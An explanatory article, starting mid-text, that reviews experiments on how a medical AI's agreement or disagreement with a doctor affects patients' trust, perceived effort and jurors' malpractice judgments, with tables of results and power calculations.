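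In their abstract, Chen and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including those of using language models to impersonate human professionals and the "limited generalizability" of findings from model-generated role-play. Penn State describes the findings more broadly, as important for telehealth, medical apps and other online consultations. These settings are the closest match to the experiment, particularly when the patient and doctor exchange only text. Cheng Chen says in the release that patients there may mistake an AI for a human or a human for an AI, so a real doctor typing to a stranger could face the same doubts as Dr. Alex. A family doctor who shows a patient the software's findings in person is in a very different position.

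## Why would a machine's verdict change the impression a doctor makes?

Participants in the Penn State experiment may have doubted Dr. Alex because they think machines are usually right, because asking a machine looked like a shortcut, because the machine seemed to be taking over the decision, or because two advisers disagreed. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when the AI agrees with the doctor and what would happen if a human colleague took CareBot's place.

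### The belief that machines are right

S. Shyam Sundar, one of the four researchers, introduced the machine heuristic in the 2000s in work on how young people judge what they find online. He argued that people often decide whether to believe something before weighing its content. A feature of the technology serves as a cue that brings a rule of thumb to mind, and they use that rule to judge quickly. A reader who learns that a computer picked the day's news may think "computers don't take sides" and conclude that the selection is fair. Sundar had already found that people rated identical online news stories more highly when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them.

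The rule can also affect what people do. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people make airline reservations through either a machine agent or a human one, and people were more likely to give their credit card details to the machine. People who strongly believed that machines are trustworthy were more willing to do so than people who believed it weakly, but the two groups treated the human agent the same way.

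To measure the belief, Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire through three surveys of 1,129 people in total. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions about machines and used the answers to help write candidate statements. They then had 448 people respond to the statements to see which answers rose and fell together, and confirmed the pattern with another 411. The final questionnaire has seven statements, and a person's answers show how strongly they hold the belief. The words people used for machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Some of these are criticisms, and someone could easily think a medical AI is both expert and rigid.

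Researchers also describe a negative machine heuristic, such as the belief that machines lack human judgement. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) examined who holds positive or negative views of machines in content moderation, which means deciding which posts a website should remove. People who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and how heavily people used technology also predicted their views.

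AI disagreement would plausibly hurt most among patients who believe machines are accurate. Someone who thinks software makes a lot of mistakes can dismiss CareBot's objection as another mistake. A believer can't, and after a session with a doctor who seemed competent, now has two credible advisers who contradict each other. Penn State reports this pattern. But a patient who was certain that machines are never wrong would side with CareBot and stop wondering. Patients who respect the machine and the doctor about equally have the most reason to be unsure.

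Believers should also find AI agreement especially convincing, but nobody has reported that they did. One possible reason is that ratings had little room to rise. If participants already rated Dr. Alex's advice at 6 out of 7, agreement could add at most one point, for believers and skeptics alike, while disagreement could remove up to five. Another possible reason is that belief in machines partly reflected distrust of people. If so, some believers may have doubted Dr. Alex from the start, and CareBot's objection may only have brought out those doubts.

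The machine heuristic also fits medicine awkwardly. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues note that patients generally prefer human health providers to AI ones because they believe AI can't take account of what is unique about them. Judging whether CBT suits a particular stressed person requires that kind of individual attention. In Sundar's original account, faith in machines should help most with objective tasks such as choosing news, while the feeling of dealing with a social being should help more with emotional matters. If so, the heuristic should have given CareBot little authority in a conversation about stress. Its objection still raised uncertainty, which suggests that something besides the heuristic contributed.

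The heuristic may explain why it might matter how human the doctor seems. Sundar expected a human-like appearance to weaken people's tendency to credit a system with machine-like accuracy. A participant who found Dr. Alex human-like would then credit CareBot, but not Dr. Alex, with that accuracy, while a participant who found Dr. Alex mechanical would credit both, and CareBot would have no special authority. However, the result this would explain is one of the least secure in the experiment.

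### The suspicion of a shortcut

Older research on doctors who used computers to help with diagnosis, long before there were language models, may better explain why a doctor would seem lazier after an AI agreed. Faith in machines doesn't explain it, because people who believe AI is accurate should, if anything, think a doctor wise to consult it.

In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) tested whether using such an aid makes a doctor look less capable. In two experiments, students imagined that they might have a broken ankle or a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg). They read about a doctor who used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or a computer aid from a prestigious medical center, and then rated the doctor. In a third experiment, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room rated the same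 three kinds of doctor. Each time, people rated the unaided doctor's diagnostic ability highest, even compared with the doctor whose aid came from a prestigious center.

For a fourth experiment, Arkes and colleagues recruited 131 third- and fourth-year medical students. Some read about a doctor who followed the aid's recommendation, and others about a doctor who treated the patient more or less aggressively than recommended. These students, too, rated the unaided doctor's diagnostic ability highest. Following the aid is the study's closest match to AI agreement, though the order differs, since CareBot gave its opinion after Dr. Alex had made a recommendation.

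Unlike these ratings, which concern skill, the Penn State result concerns effort. A doctor may turn to a computer because the case is too hard or because thinking about it is too much trouble, and a patient who sees only that the doctor used a computer can't tell which. The Penn State participants had more information because they had just had a session with Dr. Alex, but some apparently still saw the request to CareBot as a way of avoiding work.

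Patients seem to mind a doctor seeking advice from a machine, but not from a colleague. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, compared ratings of a doctor who used a computer aid, one who asked an expert colleague, and one who had no help. People rated the unaided doctor above the one who used the computer, but not above the one who asked the colleague.

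The difference in effort could explain this. To consult a colleague, a doctor has to find one, describe the case and listen to the answer, while consulting software takes a few clicks. The screen could also be the problem, since the doctor has to turn away from the patient to use it. And people who read a scenario see no white coat or framed diplomas, so they may attach more importance to the computer than they would in a clinic.

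Who gets the credit may matter as much as how much effort the doctor shows. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes an experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo in which psychology students read about a doctor who considered several causes and ordered a series of tests. If the doctor followed a computer aid and got the diagnosis right, students thought less of the decision than when the scenario mentioned no aid. If the doctor followed the aid, got the diagnosis wrong and harmed the patient, they considered the doctor less negligent. The students seem to have given the aid part of the credit for success and part of the blame for failure. The doctor was equally thorough in every version, so a lack of visible work can't explain the lower rating.

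This fits the Penn State result fairly well. When CareBot agreed, participants may have given it some of the credit that would otherwise have gone to Dr. Alex. They never found out whether CBT helped them, so they had no occasion to divide blame between the two.

Public attitudes seem to have softened since Arkes and colleagues ran their experiments. Nurek and Kostopoulou cite later work in which people preferred an expert using an aid over an expert or an aid alone. In their own experiment, 730 UK adults imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consulted an "NHS-approved computer program", which listed possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out the one serious disease among them. Only 6% of participants thought doctors should never use such programs, while 17% thought they should always use them.

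People were also more satisfied when the doctor followed the program's advice, by about 20 points out of 100 when the test was noninvasive. Worry made them less satisfied with a doctor who ignored the advice, but not with one who followed it. After participants learned what was wrong with them, they were more satisfied with a doctor who had followed the advice to do a noninvasive test, by 17 points if the disease was not serious and 31 points if it was.

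However, following the advice also meant ordering a test. Participants may have been pleased that the doctor was doing something about their stomach pain, whatever the computer recommended. They were more satisfied when the recommended test was invasive, which the researchers had not expected, perhaps because a more demanding test looks like a more serious effort. The doctor used a program in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty that Arkes and colleagues found still exists. It probably does, at least in part, because in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, any mention of AI lowered ratings of a doctor's competence.

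The idea of a shortcut is less helpful when the AI disagrees with the doctor. A doctor whose advice the AI rejects might look careless, as if more thought would have caught the problem. But the doctor then has to reconsider the case or defend the advice, which looks like work. Since the idea can explain why a doctor would seem lazier after either verdict, it can't settle whether the journal abstract or the press release reports the direction of the result correctly.

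### The question of who decides

Sundar was studying agency, the capacity to make decisions and act on them, before the Penn State team wrote of "agency negotiation". In *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020), he argues that as machines do more on their own, people gain convenience but worry about losing control. He was writing mainly about media, such as apps that choose what someone reads or watches next. He proposed studying how people are affected both by what a feature of an AI system symbolizes to them and by what it enables them to do. In a consultation, both the AI's involvement and the information in its verdict may affect a patient's view of the doctor.

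Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues treat agency as a process in which people and machines negotiate control. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people's repeated actions create the rules that later guide them. For example, if the doctors at a clinic revised their plans whenever the software disagreed, then after a year a doctor who ignored it would have to explain why, even though nobody had ordered them to follow it. A patient in a single consultation sees only one round of this process and has to guess from it who is in charge.

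When an AI agrees with a doctor, it could make the doctor look redundant. This would explain why Chen and colleagues found that agreement made the advice more believable but made the doctor seem to contribute less.

But a patient whose doctor and AI agree could just as well conclude that the AI is redundant, since the doctor was right without it. "Superfluous" was one of the six groups of words in Yang and Sundar's research. Which one seems dispensable probably depends on what the patient already thinks of machines, and on cost. A doctor's time is expensive and hard to get, so the doctor is the more tempting one to do without.

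When an AI disagrees with a doctor, the doctor may look overruled. This fits the drop in perceived professional autonomy that Chen and colleagues reported only in their conference abstract. If what matters to patients is that the doctor stays in control, much should depend on what the doctor does next. A doctor who considers the objection and gives reasons for keeping the plan is plainly still making the decision, whereas one who drops the plan at once has let the AI make it. Similarly, epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) suggests that patients are likely to be more comfortable with AI when their clinician remains responsible for the final decision, but comfort with AI is not quite the same as trust in a doctor whom an AI has just contradicted.

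It may also matter who brings the AI into the consultation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* looked at patients who had consulted an AI themselves. Those who thought its assessment matched their physician's tended to trust the physician more and often treated the match as independent confirmation. Disagreements were uncommon and rarely led patients to favor the AI. Most patients who found a disagreement asked for clarification, reread the AI's answer in light of what the physician had told them, or saw another physician.

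In these cases the physician had not delegated anything, so AI agreement gave patients no reason to suspect laziness or lost control. This suggests that Dr. Alex made a worse impression because of asking CareBot, rather than because of CareBot's answer. The comparison is loose, because patients who already trust their physician may be quicker to see the AI's answer as matching the physician's.

In the lab's 2021 experiment, participants leaned toward following the advice of a human doctor who remembered their details, and away from following that of an AI doctor who did the same. They responded to a human doctor assisted by AI much as they did to the human doctor. The assisting AI appeared only in the doctor's introduction and gave no opinion of its own. The pattern in participants' responses fell short of statistical significance, but if it is real, patients may not mind an AI assisting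 their doctor until they hear its conclusion.

### Would a disagreeing colleague do the same?

Patients may be reacting to the disagreement itself rather than to the machine. A patient who hears two human doctors disagree also has good reason to feel less sure. In both of their abstracts, Chen and colleagues describe only an AI as the second adviser. Without a comparison group in which a human colleague gave the same verdicts, their experiment can't separate the effect of AI disagreement from the effect of disagreement in general.

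Some evidence suggests that the source of a second opinion matters little to the uncertainty it creates. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI and, in some cases, a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared alongside the AI's advice, people relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. The AI gave the first opinion in this study, whereas the doctor does in a consultation, but people seem to have reacted to having a second opinion rather than to its source.

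Sundar's early work on news gives another reason to doubt that a machine's endorsement is uniquely persuasive. Readers liked stories more when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had chosen them, but they liked stories most when they thought other readers had chosen them.

Disagreement from any adviser may make patients unsure, but a doctor may look lazy only when the adviser is a machine. Shaffer and colleagues found a penalty for consulting a computer but none for consulting a colleague, so a doctor who asks a colleague probably wouldn't seem to be avoiding work. This evidence supports the distinction but doesn't settle the matter.

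None of these experiments had a colleague contradict the doctor in front of the patient, and it's hard to guess how patients would react. Doctors are usually polite about each other's work, so open disagreement from one might alarm a patient more than a conflicting result from software. But the patient can also attribute some of the conflict between two doctors to differences in training or temperament.

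The table sets out what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | The AI agrees | The AI disagrees | A colleague gives the verdict instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in machine accuracy | Advice is more believable, especially to believers | Patients are less sure, especially believers | Belief in machines makes no difference |
| Suspicion of a shortcut | Doctor seems lazier | Doctor seems careless, or hard-working if they respond well | Little or no penalty |
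| Concern about who decides | Doctor seems redundant | Doctor seems overruled | Doctor may seem overruled, but less replaceable by a machine |
| Conflict between advisers | Patients are surer | Patients are less sure | Same effects as with an AI |

Researchers could test these expectations with four groups, in which an AI or a colleague either agrees or disagrees with the doctor. If AI disagreement raised uncertainty by 0.5 standard deviations and a colleague's disagreement raised it by 0.2, the researchers would need about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in all, to detect the difference of 0.3 with 80% power. This is because the smallest difference between the two effects that they could detect with n people per group is 2.8 × √(4/n) standard deviations.

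### Doctors who advertise their agreement with AI

*Is AI Agreement Reassuring?* did compare AI with human experts, but in a doctor's online profile, the kind of information people often look up before a first visit, rather than in a consultation. The 415 participants reviewed a profile stating that the doctor's diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with either AI decision support systems or human experts. Neither statement had a significant effect on how credible the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to visit.

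The effect of the statement about AI depended on what participants believed about machines. Among those with low or moderate belief in the positive machine heuristic, it made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy, and made people less inclined to visit. People who don't think much of a machine's judgement may find it strange for a doctor to boast about its approval.

The same drop appeared among people with *low* belief in the negative heuristic. This is harder to explain, because these people see little wrong with machines and should have been the least likely to object. Perhaps they trusted the machine over the doctor and wondered about the 10% of cases in which the two disagreed. Or perhaps many of them had no strong views about machines, positive or negative, and saw no reason to mention AI in the profile.

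Finding no overall effect doesn't rule out a small loss of trust. With two groups of about 207 people each, researchers would miss a drop of 0.2 standard deviations nearly half the time.

The profile experiment fits the Penn State result in that both suggest an AI's agreement can hurt people's impression of a doctor. Dr. Alex seemed lazier, and the doctor in the profile seemed less competent to some readers. The findings about people's beliefs are also compatible. Skeptics thought less of the doctor in the profile because of AI agreement, while believers in machine accuracy became especially unsure when CareBot disagreed with Dr. Alex. If both patterns hold in real clinics, a doctor who consults an AI in front of patients risks lowering skeptics' opinion of them when it agrees and making believers unsure when it disagrees.

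The two experiments' results fit together less well on credibility, which was higher after CareBot agreed but did not rise with the statement in the profile. This may be partly because CareBot assessed one piece of advice to one person, while the profile summarized a doctor's record with other patients and gave the reader no advice to believe or doubt. And if the Penn State experiment had only two groups, the whole difference could have come from disagreement lowering credibility, in which case the results don't conflict.

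Agreement with human experts didn't help the doctor in the profile either, which counts against the idea that patients welcome any endorsement. Most people probably assume that a qualified doctor agrees with other experts nearly all the time, so 90% may have sounded ordinary or even a little low.

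## How do people judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI in other experiments?

Other experiments on disagreement between a doctor and an AI had more participants than Penn State's, and their imagined patients faced cancer or brain damage rather than everyday stress. In most of these experiments, people thought less of a doctor who found no problem when the AI flagged one.

### A small lump on a lung scan

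Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. The scan showed a small lump. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions of the result, first in a medical record and then in a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

In one version, a radiologist read the scan alone. In another, an AI system called LungDetect AI agreed with the radiologist. In the other two, they disagreed. In an undercall, the doctor sees less risk than the AI and advises less testing, while in an overcall, the doctor sees more risk and advises more testing. In the table, "low risk" means a 1% to 2% chance of cancer, and "medium risk" means 5% to 15%.

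| | Radiologist alone | AI agrees | Overcall | Undercall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist's reading | 7 mm, low risk | 7 mm, low risk | 9 mm, medium risk | 7 mm, low risk |
| AI's reading | None | 7 mm, low risk | 7 mm, low risk | 9 mm, medium risk |
| Radiologist's advice | Repeat scan in six months | Repeat scan in six months | More imaging now | Repeat scan in six months |
| Agreement with the advice (1 to 6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | **4.01** |
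| Chose what the radiologist advised | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | **47.9%** |
| Would recommend the radiologist (1 to 10) | 7.24 | 7.40 | 7.43 | **6.47** |
| Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | **6.82** |

The undercall version did worst on every measure, and the other three versions did not differ significantly from one another. The radiologist and the AI disagreed by only 2 millimeters, yet fewer than half of the people who read about an undercall chose to wait six months, as the radiologist advised.

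To compare this penalty with the Penn State experiment, we convert it to standard deviations. Madanay and colleagues give standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07 for agreement with the advice, in groups of about 400 people. A group's standard deviation is its standard error times the square root of its size, so it was about 0.065 × √400 = 1.3 points. The undercall lowered agreement by 4.57 − 4.01 = 0.56 points, or 0.56 / 1.3 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations. By the earlier power calculation, researchers who split 135 participants into two groups would miss an effect of that size about three times in ten, and those who split them into three would miss it nearly half the time.

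Ratings of the radiologist fell by 0.63 points, less than ratings of the advice did. The standard deviation was about 2.1, so the drop was about 0.3 standard deviations. The radiologist's ratings are this experiment's closest measure of trust in a doctor, and a study with 135 participants would fail to detect a drop that small more than half the time.

### Agreement brought the radiologist nothing

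Chen and colleagues found that Dr. Alex's recommendation was more credible when CareBot agreed with it. In the lung scan experiment, however, people agreed with the radiologist's advice about as much when there was no AI (4.57) as when the AI backed it (4.55). The groups were large enough to make a sizeable benefit from the AI's agreement unlikely. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.18 points either way, so any true gain was probably no more than 0.16 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

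The two findings may not conflict if the Penn State experiment had only two groups. In the lung scan ratings, Madanay and colleagues found a gap of 4.55 − 4.01 = 0.54 points between AI agreement and an undercall. All of it came from the disagreement, but without the group that had no AI, they could have credited it to the agreement.

The AI's agreement did not appear to harm the radiologist's ratings either. People rated a radiologist whom the AI supported slightly higher than one who worked alone (7.55 against 7.45), though chance could easily explain the difference. Madanay and colleagues did not ask about laziness, so some participants may have suspected it without giving the radiologist a lower rating. But their radiologist also gave less cause for suspicion than Dr. Alex did. The AI's reading was in the record beside the radiologist's own, whereas participants watched Dr. Alex finish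 a consultation and then consult an AI.

### Is it really safe to advise more than the AI?

An overcall doesn't seem to have made people judge the radiologist more harshly, but the experiment can't quite establish that. In the undercall comparison, the radiologist saw the same lump and gave the same advice as the radiologist who worked alone, so only the AI's verdict was different. In the overcall, the radiologist's advice was different too, and no group read about a radiologist who recommended immediate imaging without a conflicting AI verdict.

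Suppose a radiologist working alone who advised more imaging would have scored 5.0 for agreement. The AI's objection would then have lowered the score by 5.0 − 4.63 = 0.37 points, and the popularity of the advice would have hidden the drop. A fifth group, in which a radiologist working alone gave this advice, would have shown whether this happened.

The advice probably appealed to many participants. Madanay and colleagues asked people whether, in medical situations, they lean toward waiting or taking action, and toward doing only what is necessary or everything possible. They classed 650 participants as maximizers, who want more treatment, 302 as minimizers, who want less, and 654 as neutral.

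Maximizers agreed with the overcalling radiologist 0.82 points more than neutral participants did, while minimizers agreed 0.43 points less. With an undercall, maximizers agreed 0.47 points less than neutral participants. Minimizers agreed 0.14 points more, which was not significant. If each group had the same mix of people as the whole sample, the average scores were roughly these:

| | Minimizers | Neutral | Maximizers |
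| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overcall: radiologist advises more than the AI | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Undercall: radiologist advises less than the AI | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Minimizers judged a radiologist who overcalled about as harshly as people in general judged one who undercalled. The average of 4.63 doesn't show this because maximizers outnumbered minimizers by more than two to one. A doctor who recommends more than the AI does takes little risk with a patient who wants everything done, but a real risk with one who would rather avoid hospitals.

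Oddly, minimizers didn't reward the radiologist who told them to wait. Madanay and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the AI more accurate and deferred to it in both disagreements. Earlier research found that minimizers change their minds in response to evidence more readily than maximizers do. Or a possible cancer may have frightened even people who usually avoid tests. When the AI and the radiologist agreed, people were content to wait six months, so they objected to waiting only when one of the two recommended against it.

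Most participants were not people who would normally have this scan. Doctors offer lung screening mainly to people at high risk, such as heavy smokers, and Madanay and colleagues expect them to find an undercall even harder to accept. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, a survey of US mammography patients, supports that expectation. Patients with a previous abnormal mammogram were more inclined to schedule further tests when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Their odds of doing so were about 11 times those of other patients if only the AI recommended a callback, and about 4 times if only the radiologist did. The estimates are very rough (the plausible range for the larger one runs from 2.5 to 46), but the direction makes sense, because people who have already had one cancer scare will find a second hard to ignore.

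The data also date from April and May 2024. Far more people now use AI for health questions, and the models are much better, so an AI's warning may worry patients more than it did then. Or patients may have seen enough AI mistakes to dismiss such a warning.

### Was CareBot's objection an undercall or an overcall?

CareBot's disagreement with Dr. Alex's recommendation to try CBT could mean several things. If CareBot would have recommended no treatment because the participant's stress was ordinary, Dr. Alex had advised more than the AI, as in an overcall. If it would have recommended medication or a psychiatric assessment, Dr. Alex had advised less, as in an undercall. If it would have recommended another kind of therapy, the disagreement was neither.

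The disagreement is perhaps most naturally read as an overcall, since a patient who hears only that CBT is unsuitable is left with less treatment than before. If so, the lung scan results suggest it should do Dr. Alex little harm on average. But Chen and colleagues found that disagreement made participants less sure, which in turn made them less trusting.

One explanation is that Madanay and colleagues asked whether people agreed with the advice, not how unsure they felt. A person can agree that more imaging is sensible and still be more uncertain about the lump than before. Extra imaging would at least resolve that uncertainty, whereas someone who wonders whether CBT suits them can only try it for some weeks and see.

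It may also matter that participants had no reason to fear a missed disease. With an undercall, the patient can easily picture the dreadful result if the doctor is wrong. Participants who doubted Dr. Alex had little to fear from a mistake, so their doubts probably had another source, such as the suspicion that Dr. Alex had misunderstood them. A researcher could test this by varying whether CareBot objects that CBT is too much, that it is too little, or that something else would work better.

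### Would people have the biopsy?

Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would agree to a biopsy after a mammogram when a physician and an AI gave them advice. A biopsy removes a little tissue to test it for cancer, and is more unpleasant than a scan. The researchers presented the work, *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They first interviewed nine people, who wanted empathy and a say in the decision, and liked the idea of having every case checked twice. Then they ran an experiment with 339 people in which the physician's and the AI's recommendations either matched or conflicted.

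When the physician and the AI both recommended a biopsy, 99% of participants chose one. When both advised against it, 25% wanted one anyway. When the two conflicted, Detjen and colleagues report that 97% followed the physician, whereas 66% followed the AI if it recommended the biopsy. The 97% must refer to cases where the physician recommended a biopsy and the AI advised against it, because the two figures add up to more than 100% and so can't describe the same situation. When the physician advised against a biopsy and the AI recommended one, only 34% followed the physician.

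The lung scan experiment fits the same pattern if we look at which option people chose, rather than whether they followed the radiologist.

| Who advised the further procedure? | Chose more imaging now (Madanay and colleagues) | Chose a biopsy (Detjen and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 37% | 25% |
| Only the AI | 52% | 66% |
| Only the doctor | 64.5% | 97% |
| Both | Not tested | 99% |

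In both experiments, the doctor's recommendation moved more people than the AI's did. But the AI had much more influence when it recommended a biopsy than when it advised against one. When the physician thought a biopsy unnecessary, a recommendation from the AI raised the share of people who chose one from 25% to 66%. When the physician wanted a biopsy, an objection from the AI lowered the share only from 99% to 97%.

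Detjen and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, because people said they trusted physicians more than AI but often followed the AI's recommendation anyway. Choosing what the AI recommends may therefore not mean that a patient has lost trust in the physician. A woman who has a biopsy against her physician's advice may think the physician is very probably right and still want to be certain. Madanay and colleagues asked people about both their choice and the radiologist, and found that an undercall made people think somewhat less of the doctor and somewhat less likely to follow the doctor's advice, though the effect on their opinion of the doctor may be much smaller.

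Whether patients choose a biopsy matters a great deal even if they still trust their doctor. Of 100 women whose physician rightly thinks they don't need a biopsy, about 25 would have one anyway if the AI agreed with the physician. If the AI wrongly recommended a biopsy and the women were told, about 66 would have one, so the AI's mistake would cause about 41 more needless biopsies. These figures are based on hypothetical choices, and some of the women would surely change their minds at the clinic.

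A study in Milan asked real patients directly about trust. Pesapane and colleagues gave each of 600 women having routine mammograms one of four imagined reports, as described in EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*. When the report included an AI result that conflicted with the radiologist's, without explanation, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale. The share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who would seek a second opinion rose from 8.7% to 50%. AI in this setting flags possible abnormalities, so it had probably flagged something the radiologist had not. Trust of 73 is still fairly high, and many of these women seem to have still trusted the radiologist while wanting another human to check the image.

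### Jurors and the missed bleed

In some malpractice research, people play jurors in an invented lawsuit. Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people took part in one half of it and 682 in the other. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer.

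In the brain bleed case, the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. Half did when the AI had missed it too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the cancer case, the patient died, and 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer.

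The radiologist made the same mistake in each version of the bleed case, so the AI's result alone changed the judgment of more than a fifth of jurors. They may have reasoned that the bleed must have been visible if software could find it. That inference has some basis, but software that flags many scans will find some bleeds that a careful radiologist would miss, and will also raise many false alarms.

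Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI errs. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were also told the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it calls normal that actually contain a bleed. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI, and experts suggest that knowing these rates tempers the belief that the technology is always right.

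### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the same group published an experiment in *Nature Health* on what the radiologist could do differently. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

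The 282 participants read one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist first read the scan without the AI, then saw the AI's result and read the scan again. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions.

After the single read, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a release from Penn State, which was involved in the research, describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single read. The increase calculated from the counts is closer to 40% (75 /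 53 ≈ 1.4).

The double read almost removed the extra blame for contradicting the AI. After a double read, 53% blamed the radiologist, very close to the half of jurors in the earlier experiment who blamed a radiologist whose mistake the AI had shared. Comparing separate groups of people is risky, but it is more reasonable here because both experiments used the same hypothetical case and had similar results when the radiologist disagreed with the AI (75% after a single read and 73% in the earlier experiment).

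The radiologist who read twice had both worked harder and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, so we can't tell which difference persuaded the jurors. Patients do seem to value an opinion formed independently. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people trusted a decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of an image, unless the doctor had first reached a view alone.

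Forming an opinion before consulting the AI helped the radiologist with jurors. Dr. Alex did this too, but may not have reconsidered the case after CareBot disagreed. If patients react as jurors do, a doctor who visibly reconsiders the case after an AI disagrees should lose less trust than one who simply repeats the advice, even if the conclusion is the same. No experiment here has tested this with patients, so it is still a guess. AJMC (2026), a health care news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether a double read would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

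### Jurors know how the story ended

Experiments with jurors are a poor guide to what happens in a consultation, because jurors judge the doctor after learning that the patient came to harm, but patients have to judge when nobody knows whether the doctor or the AI is right.

In an invented example, an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and 5 of them show a bleed. A patient who hears about the disagreement could be any of the 100, so the radiologist is probably right about them. A juror would see only one of the 5 cases with a bleed, because the other 95 patients had false alarms and have no reason to sue. The juror therefore sees that the AI was right and the doctor ignored it, and can easily forget how often the doctor was right to do so.

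Jurors' judgments also differ from patients' because jurors have to decide whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, while patients want to know what to do next. A doctor can take reasonable care and still be wrong, so a patient might reasonably ask for another scan without thinking the radiologist had been careless.

Patients do think about blame in advance, though. In the Milan study, the share of women who would consider legal action rose from 38.7% to 60.7% when the AI's result conflicted with the radiologist's, even though nobody in the study had yet been harmed. Even 38.7% is so high that the women were presumably imagining a cancer that was found later.

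Researchers could measure how much hindsight matters by having all jurors judge the doctor's decision but telling only half of them what happened to the patient. Neither brain bleed experiment did this.

### The wrong dose of chemotherapy

Older experiments show how rejecting an AI's advice can count against a doctor when the AI recommends a treatment rather than reads a scan. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to advise on chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from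 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US courts usually leave the decision to a lay jury.

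Both teams focused on whether a doctor should accept or reject a given piece of AI advice. People thought a doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made little or no difference to how reasonable the doctor seemed. But a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of disagreeing with the AI and the effect of the dose. We can separate them by comparing doctors who gave the *same* dose, with the AI either for or against it.

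| Participants | Standard dose: AI for it → against it | Nonstandard dose: AI for it → against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 → 4.55 (−1.22) | 5.09 → 3.87 (−1.22) |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 → 5.03 (−0.42) | 5.16 → 4.74 (−0.42) |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 → 4.94 (−0.30) | 4.80 → 4.73 (−0.07) |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 → 5.79 (−0.24) | 6.07 → 5.31 (−0.76) |

(The physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, plainly a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

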